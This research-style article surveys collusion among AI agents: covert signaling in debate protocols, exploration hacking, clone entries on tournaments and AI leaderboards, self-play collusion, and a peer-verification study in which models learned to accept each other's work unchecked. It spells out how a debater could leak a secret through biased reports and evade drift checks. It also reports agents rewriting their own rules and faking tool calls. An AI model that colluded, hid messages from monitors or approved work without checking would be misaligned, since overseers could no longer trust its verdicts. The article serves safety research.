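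Without a second debater, the prover could collude only with the judge. Developers can't ask a person to judge millions of debates, so they would probably train a model to imitate human judges. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, warn that such a model might deliberately misrepresent human judgment, perhaps in collusion with the system in training. Making the debaters' rewards zero-sum doesn't prevent this, because the judge is a third player whose reward isn't part of the sum. Developers could at least detect frequent errors by comparing a random sample of the model's verdicts with those of real people.

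### Winning honestly while passing on a secret

A debater may also have a goal it can achieve without a wrong verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The debater proves that it is. But it chooses evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage, when nobody had asked about the cause.

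The simplest way for a debater to pass on a secret is to choose between equally good answers. Suppose it repeatedly has to name one example of a fault, and half of the valid examples are in the first half of a file. It can pick from the first half 60% of the time to signal "yes" and 40% of the time to signal "no". Every example it names is valid, but after 100 choices, an observer who knows the code can read the signal correctly about 97% of the time.

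Holland and colleagues analysed this problem in one of the 2023 doubly efficient protocols. One debater works through a long computation and reports the probability of each step's result. A cross-examiner can stop the debate and dispute a report, and the judge then tests that step by sampling. The judge has to tolerate small errors because nobody can estimate the probabilities exactly. In the most favourable case, where errors in single steps have a limited effect on the outcome, the judge rejects a report only if it appears to be off by at least 1/600.

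A debater can exploit this tolerance by adding a tiny amount to every report if its secret is "yes" and subtracting it if the secret is "no". Holland and colleagues proved that a bias below 1/2,400 barely affects the debater's chance of winning. A debater that would win about 90% of the time with perfect reports still wins between 88.7% and 91.3% of the time. The cross-examiner gains nothing by objecting, because the judge would accept the disputed report. Competition therefore does not prevent this signaling, even if the debaters' interests are completely opposed.

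The information that leaks grows in proportion to

(bias)² × number of steps,

until the whole secret is out. Halving the bias means that the debater needs four times as many steps. At a bias of 1/2,400, revealing a large part of a one-bit secret takes on the order of six million steps. A debate of a hundred steps would leak almost nothing in this way, so the danger lies mainly in very long computations and in protocols that tolerate larger errors. Choosing among valid examples is a much faster channel.

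To counter this, Holland and colleagues also let the cross-examiner complain about a persistent drift. The judge averages the errors over the last *W* steps. Random errors largely cancel, while a constant bias remains, so a longer window lets the judge detect smaller biases. With a window of 256 steps, a debater with a constant bias of 1/2,400 or more wins at most one debate in 150, while an unbiased debater with a true claim still wins at least 60% of debates. Detecting a bias half as large takes a window four times as long. The debaters do no extra sampling, but the judge has to test every step in the window.

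A debater could evade the check by reversing the direction of its bias at every other step, in a pattern the recipient knows. The errors would then average out to zero, but the recipient could still decode them. The check also depends on the cross-examiner complaining, which it won't do if its goal is to let the secret out. Holland and colleagues claim only to have limited the strategy they studied. A judge who audited random windows without waiting for a complaint would remove the reliance on the cross-examiner, but this would require more sampling.

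Buhl and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap. They expect that a debate about whether a research paper contains false claims could miss statements that are true but misleading, or choices that are harmful only in combination.

### Will training reach the equilibrium?

The guarantees describe what debaters do once they have learned to play well. Buhl and colleagues examine what a developer would have to show to rely on these guarantees. They sketch a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use) for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. The developer trains the agent through prover-estimator debate and keeps training it while it is in use.

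The first main claim in this safety case is that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, where neither debater could do noticeably better with any other policy. The developer has to show that computationally feasible debaters can play such an equilibrium, that training has settled, and that it has settled on this equilibrium rather than a worse outcome. A mathematical proof could support the first point, and flat reward curves would support the second. Buhl and colleagues offer only weak evidence for the third, which is that efficient methods exist for games small enough to list every strategy.

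They consider exploration hacking the main danger, where a model avoids trying a strategy that training would reward. For example, a debater would earn more reward by exposing its opponent's lie, but if neither debater ever does so, training can't reinforce it. Collusion can therefore survive training even though it is not an equilibrium.

Buhl and colleagues don't know how to rule out collusion, though they suggest several approaches. One is to freeze the prover and keep training its opponent. If the prover's reward stays about the same, this is some evidence that the prover hadn't been holding back. But an opponent that is holding back would produce the same result. A more convincing test would be to train a new opponent separately, starting from a different model, and check whether it wins more often.

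They conclude that a developer could not yet make a strong safety argument from debate. In their sketch, they also allow for some remaining errors and assume the agent will use them in the most harmful way it can, so the sketch applies only where a few wrong answers can't cause a disaster.

### An attempt to train a prover and an estimator

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models through prover-estimator debate. Two copies of the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 debated multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long. The prover argued for an answer and divided its claim into subclaims, and the estimator assigned each subclaim a probability. Larger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, served as the judge.

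Training ran for up to 100 rounds, with three debates per question. Guan and Hou updated the estimator after every round and the prover after every fifth, so the prover would face an opponent that had adapted to it. This follows Brown-Cohen and colleagues' advice to let the estimator learn faster.

The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60% with no clear upward trend, and the prover's average reward remained mostly negative. In one transcript from a three-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the original claim, and the estimator rated everything close to 50%. An eight-billion-parameter version did no better after 120 rounds of training, which took four days.

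Guan and Hou say the debaters converged on degenerate strategies, and conclude that training may be unable to find an equilibrium that rewards honesty. Their measurements support a more modest conclusion, because the prover hardly changed from the model they started with. They therefore saw little learning of any kind, honest or collusive. The debates were also too short to contain the hidden flaws that the protocol is meant to handle.

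Guan and Hou also changed the game by rewarding the estimator for accurate probabilities, whereas the original protocol gives it the negative of the prover's reward. The two rewards therefore no longer added up to a constant, and the theorems about equilibrium did not apply directly. Guan and Hou say their results don't refute prover-estimator debate. The results do show that a developer can't assume small models will learn it, and that the judge's verdicts and the quality of the subclaims need attention first.

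### Should debaters compete at all?

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, argue that competition itself contributes to debate's failures. A debater that cares only about the verdict may fabricate evidence or sound more confident than it should. They point out that even without collusion, competitive debate can have a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the messages contain no information about the right answer and the judge does no better than without a debate.

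Their alternative is collaborative debate, in which the debaters begin with their own opinions but are instructed to supply missing evidence, acknowledge each other's good points and look for weaknesses on both sides. Chen and colleagues compared this with competitive debate and with a format in which the debaters are asked to reach a consensus.

The task was to find errors in GPT-4's answers to three kinds of problem. The table shows the average F2 score over ten runs, on a scale from 0 to 100. F2 weights missed errors more heavily than false alarms. The first model in each pair also served as the judge.

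| Debaters | Better model alone | Collaborative | Consensus | Competitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B | 81.0 | 83.5 | 82.1 | 62.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini | 81.0 | 83.1 | 82.4 | 71.0 |
| GPT-4o mini, Mistral Small | 81.0 | 79.4 | 76.9 | 42.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Small | 77.3 | 79.8 | 77.2 | 60.8 |

Collaborative debate scored 12 to 37 points higher than competitive debate. Its advantage over a single good model was much smaller, and with GPT-4o mini and Mistral Small it did slightly worse than GPT-4o mini alone. In a separate test, switching the judge changed the average score by 0.03 points in collaborative debate and by almost 23 in competitive debate. This suggests that the transcripts of competitive debates misled some judges much more than others.

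Part of the difference may come from things other than cooperation. The collaborative format also required debaters to quote their evidence, and it included confidence ratings and a check that the quotations were exact. An organiser could add all of these to a competitive debate. The collaborative format also skipped the debate when both models initially agreed. When Chen and colleagues added this rule to competitive debate, its results improved but were still worse than those of collaborative debate for every pair of models.

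The theoretical case is weaker than the experimental one. Chen and colleagues compare the worst equilibrium of competitive debate with the best equilibrium of collaborative debate, so their ranking partly reflects their choice of equilibria. They also model competitive debate as "cheap talk", in which messages don't directly affect payoffs. In Li and colleagues' protocol, the judge checks the last claim directly and a challenger can win by leading the judge to a falsehood, so empty talk is no longer a good reply to a lie.

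Other experiments are more favourable to critics. *When does debate help a weak judge?* tested debate on programming and logic problems whose answers a program could verify. A critic read the proposed answer and could agree or disagree with it. This improved the reward labels for three of five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge, compared with letting the proposer defend its answer unopposed. Because the critic can agree, it doesn't have to argue for a falsehood when the proposer is right, which avoids one cause of the misleading arguments that Chen and colleagues observed.

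The main difficulty in using collaborative debate to prevent collusion is deciding how to reward the debaters. Chen and colleagues instructed their debaters but didn't train them. Their theory assumes that each debater wants to give the judge information about the correct answer, but a developer can't calculate a reward for doing this without knowing the answer. If the developer instead rewards both debaters for convincing the judge, both gain by supporting the same convincing lie, and neither gains by exposing it. The developer could train them on questions with known answers, but would then have to trust them to remain truthful on questions whose answers it doesn't know.

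## What happens when the players are copies of one model or entries from one owner?

In 2004, Graham Kendall and two colleagues re-ran a contest that the political scientist Robert Axelrod had held 20 years earlier. Programs played the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the repeated version of the game in the first section. Researchers say that a player who holds back "cooperates" and one who competes "defects". Tit-for-tat won Axelrod's contest by cooperating first and then copying its opponent's last move. Axelrod had allowed one program per entrant, but the 2004 organisers invited people to enter several. A team from the University of Southampton entered about half of the 223 programs and took the top three places.

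### How the Southampton programs won

Rogers, Dash and colleagues entered four teams of 28 programs, 112 in all, in the tournament they describe in *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament* (2007). A press report, *New Tack Wins Prisoner's Dilemma*, gives the number as 60. The programs could not communicate, so each began every match with a fixed sequence of moves that its teammates would recognise. Each team had a leader and many helpers. When a helper recognised its leader, it cooperated for the rest of the match while the leader defected. Helpers cooperated with each other and always defected against outsiders.

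Each round paid 3 points each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. If only one player defected, it got 5 and the other got 0. Over 200 rounds, ignoring the opening sequence, the scores would be:

| Match | First program | Second program |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat v tit-for-tat | 600 | 600 |
| Leader v helper | 1,000 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat outsider v helper | 199 | 204 |

Each helper therefore puts its leader 801 points ahead of a tit-for-tat outsider, and 27 helpers put it 21,627 points ahead. Slany and Kienreich, in *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, give the actual results for the contest's main league:

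| Rank | Program | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | StarSN (Southampton) | 117,057 |
| 2 | StarS (Southampton) | 110,611 |
| 3 | StarSL (Southampton) | 110,511 |
| 4 | Grim trigger | 100,611 |
| 5 | OmegaTitForTat (Slany and Kienreich) | 100,604 |

Princeton CITP's blog post *Tit for Tat* objected that the method worked only because the contest rewarded the single best score, since the average Southampton program apparently scored less than tit-for-tat. The table supports this. A leader and helper together earn 1,000 points instead of the 1,200 they would earn if both cooperated, and helpers earn about a third of what they could get from outsiders by cooperating.

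But rewarding average scores would not always remove the team's advantage. Rogers and colleagues also simulated a contest in which one move in ten went wrong at random. With such errors, tit-for-tat programs punish each other for accidents, but teammates keep cooperating. A team of five playing 18 outsiders averaged 2.35 points per round, while the best outsider averaged 2.22.

Random errors also make it harder for teammates to recognise each other. If both have to play a seven-move sequence perfectly, they succeed 23% of the time. The Southampton team raised this to 72% by using an error-correcting code that tolerates one wrong move in seven.

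### Limits on entries

In 2005 the organisers limited each institution to 20 programs. Southampton still won the league that had random errors, and Slany and Kienreich's own team won the league that had none. Rogers and colleagues also simulated contests that repeatedly eliminate the weakest program, which should remove the helpers. When the organiser eliminated the program with the lowest total score so far, teams of three or more programs won every time, because their helpers outscored many outsiders. Eliminating the program with the lowest score in the latest round cut a five-program team's win rate from 96% to 55%, but partly by making the result more random.

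To enforce a limit on entries, organisers also need to know who submitted each one. Slany and Kienreich submitted some of their 2004 programs under the name of an invented Romanian student, and the organisers apparently didn't notice. They also submitted an "emperor" with more than 10,000 clones, but the organisers admitted only one clone. Slany and Kienreich estimated that with 10,000 more, the emperor would have scored about 10 million points and the best Southampton program about 2 million.

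Players' moves are unreliable evidence of collusion. In a 2005 league that allowed one program per team, Slany and Kienreich noticed two weak programs that kept cooperating with the winner while it defected against them. This looked like collusion, but the two programs did the same against OmegaTitForTat, with which they had no arrangement. Slany and Kienreich also proved that no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they will collude in this way. The proof allows programs to run forever, so it doesn't apply to a contest with a time limit, but even there collusion is hard to tell from innocent weakness.

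### Why the tournament theorems don't cover extra entries

Schneider and colleagues define manipulation as changing the results of matches among a fixed list of players. An owner who enters another copy changes the list, so a rule can be completely safe from match-fixing and still be easy to defeat with copies.

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and A's owner enters *k* copies of A. Each copy beats B and loses to C. The random-pair rule, which gives the title to the winner of one randomly chosen match, never rewards match-fixing. But the copies win every match among themselves and every match against B, so one of them takes the title with probability *k*/(*k* + 2). Under Randomized Death Match, which repeatedly draws two players and removes the loser, the probability is 2*k*/((*k* + 1)(*k* + 2)).

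| Copies of A | A copy wins, random pair | A copy wins, Death Match | C wins, Death Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 50% | 33% | 50% |
| 10 | 83% | 15% | 83% |
| 100 | 98% | 2% | 98% |

Under Death Match, adding copies of A soon lowers the chance that any of them wins. Dinev and Weinberg proved that, in general, this chance approaches zero as the number of copies grows, unless the copied player is unbeaten. The copies also gain nothing by fixing matches among themselves.

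However, the last column shows a way around this protection. The copies of A knock out B, the only player that can beat C, and then lose to C. C's owner can therefore raise C's chance of winning from 33% to 83% by entering ten copies of A, without fixing a match. To prevent this, the organiser has to limit what each owner can enter, or choose a rule under which copies don't affect the result.

### Copies on AI leaderboards

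Public leaderboards for AI models face the same problem. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site then fits a score *R* to each model so that

chance that *i* beats *j* = e^(*R*ᵢ)/(e^(*R*ᵢ) + e^(*R*ⱼ)).

A leaderboard that uses the Bradley–Terry model to score models from votes can give two copies of the same model different scores, because the number of votes is limited. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports a test in which two identical copies of one model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them.

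A developer who cares only about its best placing can treat each copy as a lottery ticket. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, consider *n* developers with equally good models. If one of them submits *k* copies, its chance of coming first is

*k*/(*k* + *n* − 1).

With 20 developers, five copies raise this chance from 5% to 21%. In simulations based on Arena's data, one extra copy moved some models up at least seven places.

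Hays and colleagues' remedy is to make each developer rank its own models in advance, then cap each model's score at the lowest score among the models ranked above it. If the copy ranked first scores 1052 and the other 1069, both get 1052. If the scores are reversed, the first keeps its 1069. The developer's best score therefore averages 1060.5, the same as with one copy. The organiser needs to know which models belong to the same developer, but not which are copies. Hays and colleagues proved that with enough models and votes, a developer can gain almost nothing by submitting copies.

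Their proof assumes that a single score per model explains all its results. But a model may do unusually well against one particular opponent, and its developer could exploit this by submitting copies of that opponent. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, tested this on about 100,000 Arena votes covering 55 models. One model rose from 19th place to 4th when they added ten copies of the other model that most helped its ranking. They assumed that each copy would get the same results as the original, so part of the gain may come from counting lucky votes repeatedly.

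Giving more weight to wins by highly ranked models reduced the largest gain from 15 places to eight. But the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81 places, so the incentive remains.

### Ratings that ignore copies

A rating method is *clone-invariant* if adding an exact copy of an entry leaves every rating unchanged. Nash averaging, from *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018), is an early example for AI evaluation. It uses a zero-sum game in which two people each choose a model to play for them. In equilibrium, each person chooses at random with certain probabilities, and a model's rating is its average result against a model chosen with those probabilities. If several equilibria exist, the method uses the one that spreads the probabilities most evenly.

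Suppose a win scores +1 and a loss −1, and someone enters ten copies of A in the three-player cycle. Copies draw with each other.

| Entry | Average result against all 12 entries | Nash averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Each copy of A | 0 | 0 |
| B | −0.75 | 0 |
| C | +0.75 | 0 |

The ordinary average makes C look much better than B because C beats all ten copies of A. In the imaginary game, the ten copies share the one-third probability that A had alone, so B and C still face a copy of A a third of the time.

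Nash averaging works only for two-player zero-sum games. Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, extended clone invariance to games with any number of players and any payoffs. They use a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which a trusted device draws a combination of strategies, one for each player. Nobody can gain by deciding beforehand to ignore the device and always use the same strategy. The rating of a strategy is

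average payoff from always using it − average payoff from following the device.

In equilibrium this is never above zero. Many equilibria may exist, so the method picks one that makes the highest rating as low as possible, fixes the ratings that reach that level, and repeats for the rest. Copying a strategy only duplicates an existing condition, so it can't change the ratings.

Copying questions also leaves deviation ratings unchanged. Suppose model X beats model Y by one point on a coding question and loses by one point on a translation question. If someone submits the coding question nine more times, X leads by an average of 0.82 points. Marris and colleagues add a third player who chooses the question and earns the size of the gap between the models. X and Y have symmetric positions in this game before anyone copies a question, so their deviation ratings are equal, and they stay equal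 afterwards.

Clone-invariant ratings don't prevent match-fixing, since in the three-player cycle, A can still put B in first place by losing to it. They also don't remove the lottery-ticket advantage of entering several copies, because two copies with different measured results are no longer exact copies in the data. A slightly modified copy can also count as a new model.

Ignoring copies also has drawbacks. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) points out that Nash averaging, which ignores copies, may judge agents on only a few tasks, however many the organiser has collected. The method also prevents an organiser from repeating a task to give it more weight.

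### One set of weights on both sides

In self-play, developers often deliberately use copies of one model, so the same weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) control both players. This makes "best response" ambiguous. The term usually means the strategy that does best against an opponent whose strategy stays fixed, but changing the shared weights can change both players' strategies.

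What the model learns depends on whether the training program credits each move with the reward of the role that made it or with the total reward of both roles. Let *x* be how often one player holds back and *y* how often its opponent does. The player's average payoff is 2*y* − *x* in the first section's prisoner's dilemma and *y* − *x* in a similar zero-sum game.

| Game | Player's payoff | Credit for own role's reward | Credit for total reward |
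|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum | *y* − *x* | Learns to compete | Learns nothing |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2*y* − *x* | Learns to compete | Learns to hold back |

With separate credit, holding back lowers a player's reward by 1 whatever the opponent does. With pooled credit in the prisoner's dilemma, the total is *x* + *y*, so training rewards both roles for holding back. In the zero-sum game, the pooled rewards cancel out.

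Even with separate credit, a developer can select for collusion by choosing between versions of the model based on their average reward in self-play. In the prisoner's dilemma, a version that always holds back earns 1 per game against itself, while one that always competes earns 0. The developer would choose the colluding version even though no individual update rewarded collusion. Testing every version against the same separately trained opponents avoids this.

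### A model that sets its own tasks

*Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) uses one language model as both Proposer and Solver. The Proposer writes an optimisation problem as a description, a mathematical version and working code. The Solver sees only the description and has to reconstruct the rest.

*CompassPlay* (2026) describes a common way to reward the Proposer and the Solver in such systems. The Solver makes several attempts at each task, and a program checks them. If *s* is the share of correct attempts, the Solver's average reward is *s* and the Proposer's is 1 − *s*, so the total is 1. The Proposer earns this reward only if some attempts succeed and others fail, which discourages impossible tasks.

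This nearly fixed total leaves little to gain from collusion, but the Proposer can still earn a high reward without teaching the Solver anything. Suppose the Solver makes eight attempts at a calculation too long for it to carry out, with four equally likely answers. Each guess has a 25% chance of being right, and there is a 90% chance that at least one of the eight is. If the Proposer gets nothing when every attempt fails, it earns 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65 on average, which is almost exactly the most it can earn from any task with a fixed chance of success. *CompassPlay* changes the Proposer's reward to depend on where a task moves the Solver, instead of on difficulty alone.

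Collusion becomes worthwhile if both roles can gain from it. For example, a developer might give both a bonus whenever the Solver's mathematical version of a problem matches the Proposer's. The model could then collect the bonus every time by repeating one familiar problem, or by using wording it has learned to link to a particular solution. Shared weights make such habits easier to learn, because what the model learns as Proposer is also available to it as Solver. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* counts this transfer as a key advantage of the method, and it is useful when the knowledge transferred is about mathematics rather than how to collect the bonus.

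Checks outside the model can block some of these habits. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) describes a system in which an ordinary program runs each proposed calculation to find the true answer, so the two roles can't earn reward by agreeing on a wrong one. A separate filter decides which tasks enter the training data. It also has to reject repetitive or uninformative tasks, since a correct answer doesn't make a task useful.

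### Can copies coordinate without communicating?

Without randomness, two copies that receive the same input give the same output. In the prisoner's dilemma, they therefore either both compete and get 0 each, or both hold back and get 1 each. A copy that takes this into account may hold back even though competing is its best response. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this kind of reasoning superrationality.

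The copies don't have to be perfectly alike. Suppose a model believes that its opponent will make the same choice as it does with probability *q*. Its expected payoffs are then

hold back: *q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1
compete: 2(1 − *q*) = 2 − 2*q*.

Holding back looks better if *q* is above 3/4. An organiser can lower *q* by giving the copies different information or instructions, or by adding randomness.

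Many decision theorists reject this reasoning because one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's, and competing yields 1 more whatever the other does. An organiser only needs to know how trained models behave, and doesn't have to settle this dispute. A model trained on pooled rewards might learn to hold back against copies without reasoning about them.

Identical reasoning doesn't help with every kind of collusion. The Southampton method needed one program to lead and the others to sacrifice their scores, so copies with identical inputs could not have carried it out. They would need a distinguishing input, such as a player number or an assigned role, which most formats provide. In a two-player zero-sum game, even copies that coordinate perfectly can't raise their total reward.

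### Drexler's case for diversity

Eric Drexler argued in *Applying superintelligence without collusion* (2022) that collusion among highly capable AI systems is not inevitable. He said developers can keep diverse systems with differing aims from colluding, partly by controlling what the systems know and how they interact.

Using diverse systems could make it less likely that all of them collude. Suppose several systems check a dangerous plan, and each has a 90% chance of keeping quiet about it. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them keep quiet is 35% with ten systems and 0.5% with 50. If they are copies that always decide alike, the chance stays at 90% however many the developer adds. The developer also has to be able to recognise a true warning, or a colluding majority could outvote the one honest system.

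Eliezer Yudkowsky had already objected to schemes of this kind in *AGI Ruin* (2022), where he argued that sufficiently advanced systems could coordinate by reasoning about each other's code, even if developers set them against each other. Differences between the systems would then protect the developer only as long as the systems couldn't predict each other well enough to rely on a deal.

Systems from different companies may not be very independent. Developers train them on much of the same text and with similar methods, so they may share blind spots. Systems with different aims may also share an interest, such as avoiding closer supervision, and that can be enough for them to collude.

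These objections weaken Drexler's argument but do not refute it, because he claims that developers can create conditions that prevent collusion, not that any mixture of systems is safe. His argument gives little support to using many copies of one model with different instructions, unless tests show that the copies make decisions independently.

### Models that favour their own answers

Copies can also help each other without planning to if a model prefers answers that resemble its own. *Mitigating collusive self-preference by redaction and paraphrasing* treats this as collusion, which it defines as an agent failing to keep to its assigned role because of interaction with other agents. A judge that favours a copy's answer fits this definition even if neither intends to help the other.

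Redaction removes parts of an answer that could reveal its author, and paraphrasing changes its wording. The article concludes that altering answers can reduce superficial self-preference, but that eliminating self-preference can be hard. One likely reason is that a judge may agree with a copy's reasoning as well as recognise its style. If the judge and the copy misunderstand a question in the same way, the wrong answer will still look right to the judge after paraphrasing.

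An organiser can test for this by using questions with known answers and comparing how often the judge accepts wrong answers from its own copies and from other models, before and after paraphrasing. If the judge still accepts wrong answers more often from its own copies after paraphrasing, the organiser needs a different judge, because hiding the author's identity won't correct an error that the judge and the author share.

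## When AI agents grade each other, can honest grading be the best response?

In peer verification, honest verdicts can be a best response if the organiser scores them against something outside the agents' control, such as a record that the reviewer received the evidence. If the organiser can only compare the agents' reports with each other, honesty can still be an equilibrium, but the agents can often earn more by coordinating.

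### Why two reviewers stop checking

*PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies a peer-verification game that Shi, Zhang and Yang devised. Two AI agents play ten episodes of five steps each.

1. Each agent completes its own task, such as analysing some code, and the output of its tools goes into a log.
2. The agents exchange messages for five rounds.
3. Each agent accepts or rejects the other's work. The rule allows it to accept only if it has received the other's complete log.
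4. Both agents learn whether their verdicts matched the truth. Each matching verdict earns 10 points, which go to both agents.
5. Each agent writes a private note that it can read in later episodes.

Each message is limited to 200 characters, so an agent can send only about 1,000 characters in an episode. Logs are typically 3,000 to 17,000 characters long, so the complete log never arrives, and an agent that follows the rule has to reject every time.

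The points reward the opposite. If the partner's work is correct with probability *p*, a verdict made without the log earns on average

accept: 10*p*
reject: 10(1 − *p*).

Accepting earns more points whenever *p* is above 1/2. Luo and colleagues used a model that solved about 87% of its tasks, so blind approval earns 8.7 points on average, compared with 1.3 for following the rule.

Accepting brings an agent a higher reward whatever verdict its partner gives, so the agent can gain without the partner's help. The format therefore fails even the weakest test in the first section, which applies to one player at a time. Luo and colleagues call it collusion when both agents accept, because they approve each other's work though nobody has checked it.

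The agents learn from the feedback to accept without the log. Qwen3.6-27B, a language model, never did so in the first episode. But after a few of its rejections had been marked wrong, it began to write notes that loosened the rule, such as "I shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing". By the sixth episode, every agent had accepted without the log at least once. Both agents accepted in 65.0% of all episodes.

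The ten models in Shi and colleagues' original study colluded in 14% to 85% of episodes on the same tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 solved the most tasks and colluded in 82% of episodes, while Gemma 4 31B solved only slightly fewer and colluded in 14%. A model's competence strengthens its incentive to approve blindly, but doesn't determine whether it acts on that incentive.

### Why a penalty for bad approvals is not enough

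An obvious remedy is to penalise agents for approving bad work. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1 and an incorrect one loses 1, with an extra penalty of λ for accepting work that is wrong. Without the log, the average rewards are

accept: *p* − (1 − *p*)(1 + λ)
reject: (1 − *p*) − *p*.

Accepting pays more if 2*p* > (1 − *p*)(2 + λ). To prevent this, the penalty must be at least

λ = (4*p* − 2)/(1 − *p*).

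| Partner's work is correct | Extra penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 1 |
| 75% | 4 |
| 87% | 11.4 |
| 95% | 36 |
| 99% | 196 |

The penalty has to be larger when the agents are better at their tasks, and it grows without limit as *p* approaches 1. The developer also has to know *p*, which varies between tasks and changes during training. A very large penalty for a rare event makes training less stable, because a few unlucky approvals can outweigh everything else.

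### Rewarding evidence instead of outcomes

Luo and colleagues instead make the reward depend on whether the complete log arrived. A simple program checks this by searching the messages for the log's text.

| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Log arrived, work is correct | +1 | −1 |
| Log arrived, work is wrong | −1 | +1 |
| Complete log did not arrive | −1 | 0 |

Without the log, rejecting earns 0 and accepting loses 1, whether or not the work is correct. Rejecting is therefore better for every value of *p*, and the developer does not need to tune a penalty. If the log arrives, a reviewer that judges it correctly with probability *a* earns 2*a* − 1 on average. A reviewer that does better than guessing therefore gains more from obtaining and reading logs than from rejecting everything.

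The reward also discourages the pair from colluding. Two agents that approve each other without logs lose a total of 2, whereas they would lose nothing by rejecting. Side payments don't help, because the pair has no gain to share. But if a developer also rewarded agents for getting their own work approved, the agents could gain by trading approvals. Luo and colleagues avoid this by rewarding each agent when its own work is correct, regardless of its partner's verdict.

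### Training agents to follow the rule

Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on 192 games of six episodes each and tested it on ten-episode games with new tasks. During training, the agents still saw the misleading points from the original game. The training program used the evidence-based reward only to update the model.

The program gave each verdict its own reward and each message the average reward of the two verdicts. A private note received the reward of the agent's next verdict, which discouraged notes that loosened the rule. The program also rewarded the model for solving its own tasks, since the same weights control the worker and the reviewer. After four rounds of training, a version without this task reward solved 80.8% of its tasks and colluded in 25.0% of episodes, while the full version solved 86.7% and colluded in 8.3%.

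The results after all twelve rounds were:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes in which both agents accept without the log | 65.0% | 1.0% |
| Verdicts that accept without the log | 72.5% | 5.5% |
| Tasks solved | 87.0% | 86.5% |

The 1.0% is one episode out of 100. In the note before that episode, one agent considered whether to "simply accept her task if she accepts mine". Both agents went back to rejecting in the next episode. The change in tasks solved is small compared with its margin of error, which runs from a loss of 5.2 percentage points to a gain of 4.0.

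Luo and colleagues also paired a trained agent with an untrained one. The trained agent accepted work without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, and the untrained agent did so in 69.0%. The trained agent therefore mostly kept to the rule even with an untrained partner, but did little to change that partner's behaviour. Training may be useful even where a developer can correct the points. Luo and colleagues cite an experiment in which colluding agents kept accepting unchecked work after the incentive had gone.

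In games where the agents could send the whole log, the trained model accepted 92.3% of the time once the log had arrived, almost the same as before training, so it had not simply learned to reject everything. But in 33.0% of its verdicts in those games, it still accepted work without a complete log, down from 47.5% before training. In almost two-thirds of these cases, it had received at least 90% of the log, or all of it in a format that the checking program didn't recognise.

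Luo and colleagues tested only one environment, with two agents at a time. The trained model almost never colluded when they reworded the rule, halved the message limit or doubled it, but the tasks and the type of evidence stayed the same. The method also needs a program that can confirm the evidence arrived. A developer could use the method to require passing tests before an agent approves code, but not to decide whether an argument in an essay is sound.

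The evidence must also come from a source the agents can't alter. Luo and colleagues mention an incident at OpenAI in July 2026 in which agents faked tool calls in their own transcripts, and they suggest using signed tool outputs or logs that nobody can edit.

In the short-message game, where agents can't send the log, trained agents following the rule reject almost all work, even though 87% of it is correct. This prevents bad approvals, but the developer learns little about the work until the agents can send more evidence.

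### Peer prediction

Some work leaves no evidence that a program can check. *Peer prediction*, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, instead rewards a grader according to how its report compares with other graders' reports. It uses the fact that what one honest grader sees helps predict what another will report.

Suppose a program is equally likely to be good or bad, and two graders inspect it separately. An inspection finds no fault in 70% of good programs and 20% of bad ones. Each grader reports "pass" or "fail" and receives a payment that depends on both reports. The probabilities and payments come from an experiment about sweets in *Trick or Treat*, by Gao, Mao and colleagues.

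| | Partner reports pass | Partner reports fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Grader reports pass** | 1.50 | 0.10 |
| **Grader reports fail** | 0.30 | 1.20 |

A grader that finds no fault should expect its partner to have found none either with probability

(0.7² + 0.2²)/(0.7 + 0.2) ≈ 59%.

If the grader finds a fault, this probability falls to 34%. When the partner is honest, the grader's average payments are therefore:

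| | Reports pass | Reports fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Finds no fault** | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| **Finds a fault** | 0.57 | 0.90 |

Honesty has the higher payoff in both rows, so it is an equilibrium, and it gives each grader 0.91 on average. But if both graders always report "pass" without inspecting anything, each gets 1.50, and a grader that switched to "fail" would get only 0.30. The honest equilibrium is therefore not coalition-proof, because the two graders can move together to an arrangement that gives both a higher payoff and that neither gains by leaving alone.

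Researchers call an equilibrium like this *uninformative*, because the reports contain no information about the work. Peer prediction can't eliminate such equilibria, because if one grader's report doesn't depend on the program, inspecting the program can't help the other grader predict that report.

### Making honesty pay more than silence about the work

A designer can at least try to make uninformative equilibria pay less than honesty. *Multi-task* methods do this by comparing reports on several pieces of work, an approach that *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) develops. A simple version uses the score

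agreement on the same program − agreement expected on different programs.

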